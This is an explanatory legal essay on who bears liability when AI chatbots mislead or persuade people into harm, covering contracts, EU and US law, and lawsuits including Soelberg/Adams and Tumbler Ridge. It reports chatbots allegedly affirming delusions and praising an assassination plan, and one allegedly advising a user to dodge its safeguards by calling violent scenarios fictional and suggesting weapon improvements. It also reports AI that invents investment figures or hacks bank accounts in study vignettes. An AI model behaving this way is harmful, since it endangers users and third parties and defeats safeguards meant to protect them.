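Companies try to settle these questions in advance through contracts. AI contracts contain *indemnities*, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, and these can protect either the company that built the model or the company that uses it. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. Meta's licences for its open-weight Llama models have instead required users to protect Meta against claims arising from their use of the model. Contracts also commonly cap what one company can recover from the other.

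Suppose Pitchline paid Modelco $5,000 last year, and their contract limits Modelco's liability to one year's fees. If Ruth recovers her $100,000 from Pitchline, Pitchline can reclaim at most $5,000 from Modelco and would bear at least $95,000 itself, even if Modelco did more to cause the loss.

The cap in the companies' contract does not apply to Ruth, because she never agreed to it and two companies can't sign away a third person's rights. If she has a valid claim against Modelco, she can seek the full amount it owes her under the law, and the companies can argue about the contract afterwards.

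Terms that the injured person accepted are more likely to defeat a claim. If Ruth had clicked through a page of terms before the chat began, Pitchline might rely on a disclaimer in them, but a court may refuse to enforce it, particularly against a child. In *Garcia*, Sewell's mother renounced any contract he had made with the app's operator.

Usage policies, by contrast, tell the deployer how to behave. Anthropic's, for instance, has required a qualified professional to review the output when a business uses its models to give consumers financial advice. If Modelco had such a rule and Pitchline ignored it, Ruth could use the rule as evidence that Pitchline was careless. The rule would also help Modelco, but only if Modelco tried to enforce it. A developer that knows a customer is breaking its policy and keeps collecting the fees has shown that it foresaw the danger and tolerated it.

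The company that built the model can sometimes meet its duty to warn users by warning the deployer. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court explained that a supplier may satisfy its duty to warn the eventual users if it warns the company that buys from it and reasonably relies on that company to pass the warning on. If Modelco told Pitchline about its tests and had no reason to expect Pitchline to switch off the warning in the chat window, Modelco can fairly argue that it met its duty to warn Ruth, but it still has to explain why it released a model with that tendency.

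An indemnity also protects a developer only to the extent that the company that gave it can pay. American bankruptcy law generally disallows a co-defendant's claim for reimbursement while it is uncertain whether that co-defendant will have to pay anything. If Pitchline had promised to cover Modelco's losses and then went bankrupt, Modelco might pay Ruth and get little or nothing back. A developer therefore has reason to check a customer's finances and insurance before relying on its indemnity.

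### Europe's ban and Europe's compensation rule

The European Union deals with harmful persuasion in two separate laws. One bans it, and the other may pay for some of the damage.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they otherwise would not have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Either ban can apply even if nobody intended these effects. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

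The word "purposefully" could have left a large loophole for cases like Ruth's. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines narrow it by stating that a system can fall under the ban if it learned manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended it to. The ban would be much easier to apply to Pitchline's finished assistant than to Modelco's general model, because it covers AI systems, and a model is only part of one. The Act calls anyone who uses a system professionally a "deployer", which in this case is Dana. Pitchline is the "provider".

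The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Modelco would find it hard to argue that it didn't need to disclose its model's known tendency to invent figures.

The fines don't go to the victim. For compensation, Europeans can look to the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, so nobody needs to argue about whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Its main rules would divide responsibility as follows:

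- The manufacturer of the finished product is liable if the product was defective, even if it took care.
- The manufacturer of a defective component is liable too, if the product's manufacturer agreed to its inclusion and it made the whole product defective. It can escape by showing that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer.
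- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them. They can't use a contract to limit what they owe the victim.

If a case like Chai's arose under these rules, the company that retrained the model and sold the app would be the obvious one to sue. A group like EleutherAI would probably not be liable, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects. This division seems sensible because the company earns money from the product and can test it, while volunteers who publish code have little control over how others use it.

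The directive would help families like Sewell's much more than American law does. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive would not help Ruth, even if she lived in the EU, because it covers damage to property and data but not money lost in a bad investment.

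### Colorado's rule and the AI LEAD Act

For discrimination claims, Colorado's 2026 statute on automated decisions instead divides responsibility between developer and deployer according to their *relative fault*. If a bank's software unlawfully turned down older applicants, a court would ask how much of the fault lay in the software and how much in the way the bank used it.

This rule looks fairer to the companies than making either one pay for everything. It is harder on the victim, who may have to prove what happened inside two companies and risks losing part of the compensation if one is insolvent. The rule wouldn't apply to Ruth, because the statute doesn't cover persuasion.

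The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would come closer to covering Ruth's case. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design and inadequate warnings. A deployer would face the same liability as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also restrict contracts in which developers limit their liability to deployers. As introduced, it counts financial injury as harm, which would remove the biggest obstacle to a product claim by Ruth.

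The bill has not become law. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it before then.

### Pitchline and Modelco

The table assumes that each law applied to Ruth, wherever she lived.

| Rule | Pitchline | Modelco | Would it repay Ruth's $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American product liability | Liable for a defective assistant | Liable for a defective model, or for helping to build it in badly | Usually not, because her loss is purely financial |
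| EU AI Act ban | Could face a fine | Harder to reach, because it supplied only a model | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable as manufacturer | Liable as component maker | No |
| Colorado's 2026 statute | Share based on fault | Share based on fault | No, because it covers decisions about people |
| AI LEAD Act, if enacted | Liable if it substantially changed or intentionally misused the system | Liable for defective design or warnings | Possibly |

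Ruth is therefore left with a claim like Moffatt's, over carelessly supplied information. American courts restrict this claim more than the Canadian tribunal did. They generally require that the defendant supplied the information in the course of business, to a limited group of people it meant to guide, and some states allow the claim only against businesses that specialise in supplying information. Pitchline's assistant wrote to Ruth personally about a particular investment, so she has a reasonable argument against Pitchline. Modelco gave her no information. It supplied a model to Pitchline, and probably to many other companies, without knowing that Ruth existed.

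The law thus treats Modelco more leniently than its conduct deserves. Modelco was the only company that certainly knew the model tended to invent figures. If it kept its results from Pitchline, it seems more to blame than Pitchline for the false returns, since Pitchline could reasonably assume that a model sold for this purpose had no such fault. Pitchline would still be to blame for switching off a warning whose purpose it understood.

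If Modelco did share the results, Pitchline is more to blame than Modelco, because Pitchline would have known about the tendency, seen who was at risk, and removed the one message that might have made Ruth check. Sharing the results would reduce Modelco's blame but not remove it, because Modelco kept supplying the model to a company whose whole business was the activity its tests had shown to be unsafe.

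## What changes when the persuaded person harms someone else?

Suppose the $100,000 had belonged to Ruth's brother, who had asked her to look after it. Ruth would still be a victim of the false returns, but she would also share the blame for her brother's loss, because she ignored her bank's advice. He never saw the chat and could not check its figures, so Dana and the companies could no longer say that he had chosen to risk the money. They would argue instead that they owed nothing to a man they had never dealt with, and that Ruth had let him down.

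OpenAI is now making similar arguments in lawsuits over killings.

### One household, two lawsuits

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes complaints alleging that he had spent hundreds of hours over several months talking to ChatGPT. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he was not crazy and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. According to Courthouse News, when he said that his mother and her friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, ChatGPT allegedly treated this as part of a coordinated plot.

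Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court on 11 December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The case is now part of the same coordinated proceeding as *Raine*. Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal suit on 29 December. Both estates claim that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn of the danger, but they have to prove different things.

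| Question | Soelberg's estate, for his suicide | Adams's estate, for her killing |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI owe a duty? | He was its user | She was a stranger to it |
| What should OpenAI have foreseen? | That a deluded user might harm himself | That a deluded user might attack someone else |
| Would the death have happened anyway? | Depends on his earlier risk of suicide | Depends on where he got the idea that she was an enemy |
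| How does Soelberg's act count? | As the victim's own act | As another person's crime |
| Was the victim at fault? | OpenAI can argue that he was | Nothing suggests it |

Product liability can protect bystanders as well as buyers. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an allegedly defective drive shaft swerved into another car. The California Supreme Court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer, reasoning that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. Adams likewise had no say in which chatbot her son used or how it worked. The precedent helps her estate only if ChatGPT counts as a product, which is still in dispute.

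A negligence claim is less certain to succeed, because California courts sometimes refuse to recognise a duty even when the harm was foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman alleged that she caught Covid because her husband's employer was careless. The California Supreme Court held that employers owed workers' families no such duty, partly because the number of possible claims was enormous. The same concern could apply to OpenAI, since the relatives of its hundreds of millions of users might also bring claims. But unlike the employer, which didn't create the virus, OpenAI built the system that allegedly fed Soelberg's delusions.

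Causation may be easier to prove for Adams's death than for Soelberg's. Police reports going back to 2018 describe suicide threats and attempts by Soelberg, so OpenAI can argue that he might have killed himself without ChatGPT. But that history doesn't explain why he came to see his mother as an assassin. If the chat logs show that ChatGPT supplied or greatly strengthened that belief, a jury could find that it probably caused her death and still be unsure whether it caused his. If he firmly believed it before he raised it with ChatGPT, her estate's case is much weaker.

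### Does a crime break the chain?

A crime doesn't usually break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. A decorator who left a house unlocked, for example, was liable for the theft that followed. Adams's estate can argue that telling a paranoid man his enemies are real creates an obvious danger that he will attack them. A court that accepted this could hardly treat his attack as a reason to clear OpenAI of liability.

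Soelberg's state of mind also makes his act a poor fit for Hart and Honoré's rule about free, deliberate and informed choices. He may have planned the killing carefully, but if he thought his mother was trying to murder him, he was badly misinformed about what he was doing. That is true whether the delusion came from ChatGPT or from his illness, but it helps to make OpenAI responsible only if the delusion came from ChatGPT.

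Soelberg's estate faces an objection that his mother's does not, because courts are reluctant to compensate people for the results of their own crimes. In the English case *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman with schizophrenia killed her mother during a psychotic episode. The health trust treating her admitted negligence, but the UK Supreme Court still rejected her claim for losses resulting from the killing. Soelberg's estate can answer that it is suing over his suicide, which was not a crime. An American court might accept that distinction, but jurors would still hear how his mother died.

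### What the April 2026 ruling decided

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case while the state court dealt with the Adams case. Federal judges can do this in exceptional circumstances if a state case raises the same issues. Judge Richard Seeborg denied the request on 13 April 2026.

He had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one. In the ruling, quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he explained that ChatGPT might encourage violence towards others in a way that caused Adams's death without encouraging self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's, or the reverse. The warning claims could also come out differently, because OpenAI might have known about one danger and not the other. He also rejected OpenAI's complaint that the families were shopping for a favourable court and trying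 to recover damages twice, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Seeborg ruled only that the case could continue, without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective, whether OpenAI had been careless or whether it had caused either death.

### *Tarasoff* and the duty to warn

The two estates complain mainly about what ChatGPT said. Other plaintiffs also blame OpenAI for not alerting the police. American law rarely requires people to prevent a stranger's crime, even one they can foresee, but California made an exception for therapists.

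In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman when she returned from abroad. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This can mean warning the likely victim, calling the police or both.

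The duty has narrow limits. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. He killed a child within a day, but the court found that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened anyone in particular. A later California statute generally makes therapists liable for failing to warn only if the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states have their own rules. A Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), although the legislature has since required psychiatrists to report certain specific threats to the police.

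Even if OpenAI had a therapist's duties, they might not have helped Adams. The duty depends on what Soelberg told ChatGPT he would do to his mother, but the main allegations concern what ChatGPT told him about her. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* is closer to Poddar's case. It alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If that is true, there was no doubt from the conversation who the intended victim was.

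There are good reasons not to copy the therapists' rule. A therapist knows the patient and has training in judging danger. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users a week and its safety system wrongly flags one in 100,000 of them. If the company reported everyone flagged, the police would receive 8,000 false reports a week. Some would be about novelists, and others about people seeking help because their own thoughts frightened them. One of the dissenting judges in *Tarasoff* feared that patients who expected their therapists to report them would stop confiding in them, which could lead to more violence, and the same could happen with chatbots.

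These objections are weaker once trained staff have read a particular person's messages and found them alarming, which is roughly what happened before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for describing scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff had debated telling the police but decided against it. She had also opened a second account. Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police.

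Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in federal court in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Harrison Dupré (2026) counted 30 new suits over the shooting by early September in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter, and the victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the attack. ChatGPT's replies to her are part of the dispute. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises reports in Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by calling mass-shooting scenarios fictional. It also reportedly praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and suggested improvements.

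OpenAI argued in September that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belonged in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the province's police, schools and gun laws are at issue (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Moving the lawsuits there would also take them away from California's courts and juries, and a Canadian judge would not have to follow *Tarasoff*.

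In a further motion, which became public on 7 December, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) lists the company's other points. OpenAI says that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After a run of cautious answers in autumn 2025, she allegedly wrote that she disliked the newer versions and would use another company's AI. OpenAI says that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

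The last point helps OpenAI because it suggests that she may have done much of her planning elsewhere. The 1,800 refusals are more awkward for the company, like the hundred referrals in Adam Raine's case, because each one also looks like a sign that something was wrong.

If Van Rootselaar never named a target, *Thompson* favours OpenAI. But requiring an identifiable victim makes more sense for warning victims than for calling the police, because officers can visit a known suspect even when nobody knows whom to warn. The plaintiffs would still have to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later, which depends on what the police would have found and what they had the power to do about it.

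The aiding and abetting claim looks weaker because, after *Taamneh*, it requires knowing and substantial help, and the employees who knew about her account shut it down. Negligence fits the facts better. But if only companies that review conversations can be liable for staying silent, the safest policy for a company is not to review them. A court could avoid creating that incentive by asking whether the company had a reasonable system for finding and handling threats, as well as what its reviewers knew.

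On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed, but she allowed redactions of details such as instructions for making weapons. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. There are no reports that she has ruled on whether OpenAI owed a duty or whether the cases should move to Canada.

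### Florida State University

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. DeBois (2026) reported in October, in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*, that a Pennsylvania woman injured in the shooting had also sued.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. If none of its staff noticed him, its position is stronger than in the Tumbler Ridge cases. There are no reports of a ruling on these arguments or on the free-speech dispute in the widow's suit.

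Helping someone plan a crime differs from persuading them to commit it. If a man who has already decided to shoot people asks a chatbot only for facts, answering him is closer to lending a burglar a ladder. If the chatbot strengthened his resolve, the case is also about persuasion. Lawsuits often allege both, but the two claims need different evidence. The claim about planning depends on whether the chatbot gave him something useful that he couldn't easily have found elsewhere. The claim about persuasion depends on what he intended before and after the conversations.

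### Florida's criminal inquiry

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further than the families. His office expanded its investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges, and then he filed a civil suit against the company and Altman on 1 June 2026, according to WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). In September he proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes a plan for heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring.

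The proposal suggests that existing criminal law fits these cases badly. An accomplice must normally intend to help, and it is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. Crimes of recklessness or gross negligence are a more realistic basis for a charge. The energy company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter in 2020 after its badly maintained equipment started a wildfire. That fire needed no further human decision to spread, but a prosecutor of OpenAI would have to explain why the gunman's decision to shoot did not break the chain of causation.

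When OpenAI tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed, it cited a Canadian police investigation that is about the shooting, not the company.

### *R v Chail*

An English court has already sentenced a man whom a chatbot encouraged to kill. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. That month he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the Replika app, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

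The dates in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) make it hard to say that Sarai, Chail's Replika chatbot, gave him the idea of killing the Queen. Chail joined Replika on 2 December 2021, after he had formed the plan early that year and bought the crossbow on 9 November. Taken alone, though, Sarai's replies look terrible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts that the chatbot said it was impressed when Chail told it he was an assassin, and that it called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise".

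Sarai had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered this in the castle grounds, and Hilliard accepted that explanation. The chatbot may therefore have both encouraged the attack and helped to stop it.

The judge treated Sarai, the Replika chatbot, mainly as evidence of Chail's mental state. He found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offence and believed he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. Two psychiatrists thought the chatbot's support might have encouraged him or strengthened his intentions. Krook attributes a similar finding to the judge himself, but the judge presented it in his remarks as the psychiatrists' opinion. The company behind Replika was not on trial.

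Chail pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. Encouragement is no defence to a crime in English law, whoever gives it, so Sarai's messages could not have made him innocent. His illness reduced his punishment by about a sixth for each offence, before the further reduction for pleading guilty. None of the reduction was for the chatbot's encouragement as such. Hilliard still considered Chail's responsibility "significant", because he had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill and had then prepared for months while hiding his purpose. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, plus five years of supervision.

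A person who had sent Sarai's messages could well have been tried alongside Chail. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the Court of Appeal accepted that very little encouragement can make someone an accomplice. If a man tells a husband that he is going to kill the husband's wife, a reply of "oh goody" may be enough. The encouragement doesn't have to change the killer's mind, but whoever gives it must intend to encourage him. The law doesn't recognize software as having intentions, and there is no sign that anyone at Replika read the messages. Criminal law therefore has a gap, because there may be nobody to convict when a chatbot produces words that could make a human guilty.

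### Blaming both

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces Othello that his wife has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Both men did something terrible and could have stopped, and few people who see the play think that Iago's lie makes Othello less of a murderer, or that Othello's failure to ask more questions makes Iago less of a villain.

Reasons specific to the persuaded person, such as mental illness, can still reduce their blame. Under Connecticut law, Soelberg would not have been guilty of murder if mental illness had left him without a substantial ability to understand that the killing was wrong or to control himself. In that case he might deserve pity more than blame. OpenAI would not be less to blame as a result, and might even be more to blame, since the people most likely to believe a chatbot when it confirms a delusion are also the least able to question it.

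OpenAI differs from Iago, however, because Iago knew what he was doing. Nobody has shown that anyone at the company wanted Soelberg to fear his mother, or knew that he did. If OpenAI is seriously to blame for Adams's death, it will be because it knew its model fed delusions and released it without proper safeguards, or because it took too little care to find out. In the Tumbler Ridge case, its employees did know about a user who seemed dangerous. Their decision not to call the police looks much worse after the shooting than it can have looked in June 2025, when they could not know which alarming account belonged to a future killer. Whether it was a reasonable mistake depends on what they had read and how often such messages turn out to be harmless, not on Van Rootselaar's guilt.

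Ruth's brother would be right to be angry both with her for ignoring the bank and with Pitchline for switching off the warning.

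## How do ordinary people divide the blame?

Ruth's brother can be as angry as he likes with both Ruth and Pitchline. But if he sued them in an American court, the jury would probably have to assign each a percentage of the fault, with the percentages totaling 100. Judges decide some of the questions discussed so far, such as whether Pitchline owed anyone a duty. Jurors usually decide who was careless and how careless they were, and they bring their own ideas about machines.

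### Do people blame the machine?

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree, as mock jurors. Each read two of four invented cases in which someone lost $100,000 and an AI system was involved. The researchers first taught them to count an action as fault only if it met the negligence tests of care, causation and foresight. The jurors then divided the fault among the victim, the company that built and ran the system, the person who used it, and the AI system itself.

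About 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One gave 65 percent of the fault to a system that had deleted a shop's records, because it hadn't checked with anyone first. Another gave the same system 35 percent but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI, so mistaking software for a person doesn't seem to explain much of why jurors blamed it.

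How much people blame the machine also depends on how researchers ask. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 815 Americans rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible in a series of short stories. The user's average rank was about 1.8, followed by the developer or deployer at 2.0 and the AI at 2.2. In many of the stories, someone had passed on an AI's mistake without checking it, as when a business sent a customer a faulty report. That resembles Dana's failure to read the assistant's messages, but the averages also include stories about a student's wrong homework answer and a deliberate misinformation campaign. Reading articles that described AI in humanlike terms changed the rankings little or not at all, at least within a single session.

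### Blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues then told their jurors that the AI system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. They call it *blame leakage* when some of the AI's former share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company.

In one example, an author emailed his unpublished novel to a friend, an editor, who uploaded it to an AI system for feedback. The AI company trained the system on the file, other users extracted long passages, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. Three jurors gave identical first answers and then revised them differently.

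| Percentage of fault | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror 167, second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror 99, second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror 33, second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror 167 reassigned all of the AI's 15 percent to the company. Juror 33 gave the company less fault than when the AI also had a share, and raised the author's share from 10 to 25 percent. If a court reduced the author's damages by his percentage of fault, he would receive $15,000 less after that revision.

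Juror 99's answer counts as leakage if the company should take over the AI's whole share, as an employer can take over an employee's. In that case, 2 points leaked to the author and 6 to the editor. But juror 99 may have scaled up the three remaining numbers, which originally totalled 85, to make them total 100. Dividing each by 0.85 gives 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2, almost exactly the second answer.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73 percent) shifted some fault to the user or the victim, compared with a baseline in which the company absorbs all of the AI's share. Fault shifted to the user alone in 31 answers, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. After allowing for proportional scaling, 26 of 95 answers (27 percent) still shifted fault, 13 to the user alone, 10 to the victim alone, and 3 to both. The researchers left out two answers that had given the AI all the fault, since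 those contained no proportions to preserve.

The choice between these figures depends on a moral question that the experiment can't settle. Anyone who thinks a company should answer for everything its software does will find the 73 percent troubling, while others will accept juror 99's arithmetic and worry only about the 27 percent. Some of the leakage may also be ordinary second thoughts, because people often change their minds when they answer the same question twice. Still, the movement towards users fits Elish's warning about blame falling on the nearest human.

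### Two cases in which the company did nothing wrong

Two of the other cases look especially relevant to Ruth. In one, a fan of a TikTok influencer cloned her voice, made fake recordings of her crying that she had been kidnapped, and shared them on a forum. He made one recording with the AI system and the others with ordinary voice-cloning software. A scammer played one to the influencer's husband, who sent $100,000 without calling her to check. The police never found the scammer and couldn't tell which recording he had used.

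In the other, a man asked a fit friend for help losing weight. The friend passed on a diet from an AI system, including its warning that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first, and added his own advice to fast for 24 hours a week. The man had a kidney condition, ignored the warning, fasted, and ended up in hospital with a $100,000 bill.

Neither case shows how people judge a company whose AI misleads someone, because the researchers wrote both so that the company had not caused the harm. They told jurors that there was no evidence that the scammer had used the AI's recording, and that the dieter's doctor had testified that the diet itself was safe. A low share of the blame for the company therefore shows only that jurors followed the facts they were given.

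These two cases don't explain most of the leakage either, because they account for only about 25 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI. Even if fault leaked in all 25, it must also have leaked in at least 46 of the 72 answers about the other cases, in which the company had contributed to the harm. The 27 percent figure is less certain, because nearly all of its 26 answers could have come from the two cases in which the company was blameless.

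### How much fault jurors find in victims

Ruth might worry more about how much of the fault jurors gave the victims. In their second answers, jurors gave an average of 64.3 percent to the dieter and 41.2 percent to the shop owner whose records the AI deleted. The shop owner had ignored two emails recommending backups, and Ruth ignored her bank. But the dieter knew about his kidneys and the shop owner managed the server, whereas Ruth didn't know that the returns were invented.

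The husband in the kidnapping case is more like her, since he lost $100,000 because someone deceived him. His family's average share of the blame was close to 20 percent, but the researchers had designed the case to suggest roughly that share. They told jurors in one line whether the family should have prevented the loss and in another whether it could have, and a trial lawyer would argue about both.

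The training may have made jurors harder on victims too. In its practice problem, a pensioner had lost $100,000 to identity theft, and jurors had to say which of his actions counted as fault. The correct answer was publishing his Social Security number. The training came before both the first and second answers, so it can't easily explain why the shares of fault changed from one to the other, but it is a reason to distrust the size of the victims' shares.

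### How reliable the percentages are

Before dividing the fault, jurors answered questions about whether each party caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. These answers predicted fairly well how jurors ranked the parties by fault. When a juror thought one party had failed in more of these ways than another, the juror gave it at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons. The answers were much worse at predicting how much fault each party received. When a juror judged two parties identically on every question, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37 percent of comparisons.

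A jury might therefore be reasonably good at judging whether Pitchline was more at fault than Ruth, but poor at judging whether Pitchline's share should be 30 or 45 percent, a difference of $15,000 in Ruth's case.

In a final round, the researchers taught jurors how courts convert fault into damages and showed them a live calculation of the result. Some jurors learned rules under which one percentage point can decide whether a victim gets anything, or whether one defendant may have to pay another's share. Of their 258 answers, 10 crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 answers from jurors who had not learned such a rule. One juror cut a victim's share of fault from 50 to 49 percent, which allowed him to be paid, and called it "a small adjustment". Others gave new reasons based on the facts. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors would rarely distort their findings to suit a rule,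 and use this to support making careless deployers and users of generative AI each liable for the full damages.

### Who chose the method?

Ordinary people seem to blame Dana less if the assistant was given a goal and chose the method itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants, all using versions of one story. A man called Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and it hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated how far Henry and the AI had each caused the losses, and how much each was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the two ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

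In the first study, 50 people rated the AI's blame at 78 and Henry's at 45. The second, with about 160 people, varied how much Henry had decided. The third, with 160 more, swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking.

| What happened | Cause: Henry | Cause: AI | Blame: Henry | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
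| Henry asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells Henry to hack the bank | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells Henry to make money and he decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

Dana is most like the Henry who asks for money and lets the AI decide how to get it. Participants blamed this Henry much less than the Henry who ordered the hacking, and less than the AI. Carro and Lagnado think that when a machine follows explicit orders, people see it as lacking autonomy and blame whoever gave the orders. The law on innocent agents works similarly.

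The 50 for blame is hard to interpret, though. In the version where the AI also chose the goal, Henry had only told it about his political ambitions and his wish to fund a campaign. It is hard to say what he did wrong, yet he got 49. Some participants may have chosen a number near the middle because they weren't sure. If so, the 50 is weak evidence that people would find Dana moderately blameworthy.

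### When the AI instructs and a person acts

The role-swapped study comes closest to persuasion, because a person, Henry, does something harmful after an AI gives him instructions. Participants saw Henry as the main cause of the losses in both versions. When the AI explicitly told him to hack the bank, they rated his causal role at 84 and the AI's at 56. When it told him only to make money, the ratings were 93 and 27.

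People blamed the AI much more when it had told Henry to hack the bank (57) than when it had not (26). Henry's score differed much less, at 87 with the instruction and 94 without it. So people could blame the AI much more while hardly excusing Henry. However, the story called the AI "rogue" only in the version with the explicit instruction, which may have raised the AI's score.

However, Henry's 93 is poor evidence that jurors will hold Ruth responsible, because she believed a false sales pitch. Henry knew that hacking a bank was a crime, and he harmed strangers. The AI told him no lies, and the story describes no argument or pressure that might have persuaded him.

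### Adding a careless developer

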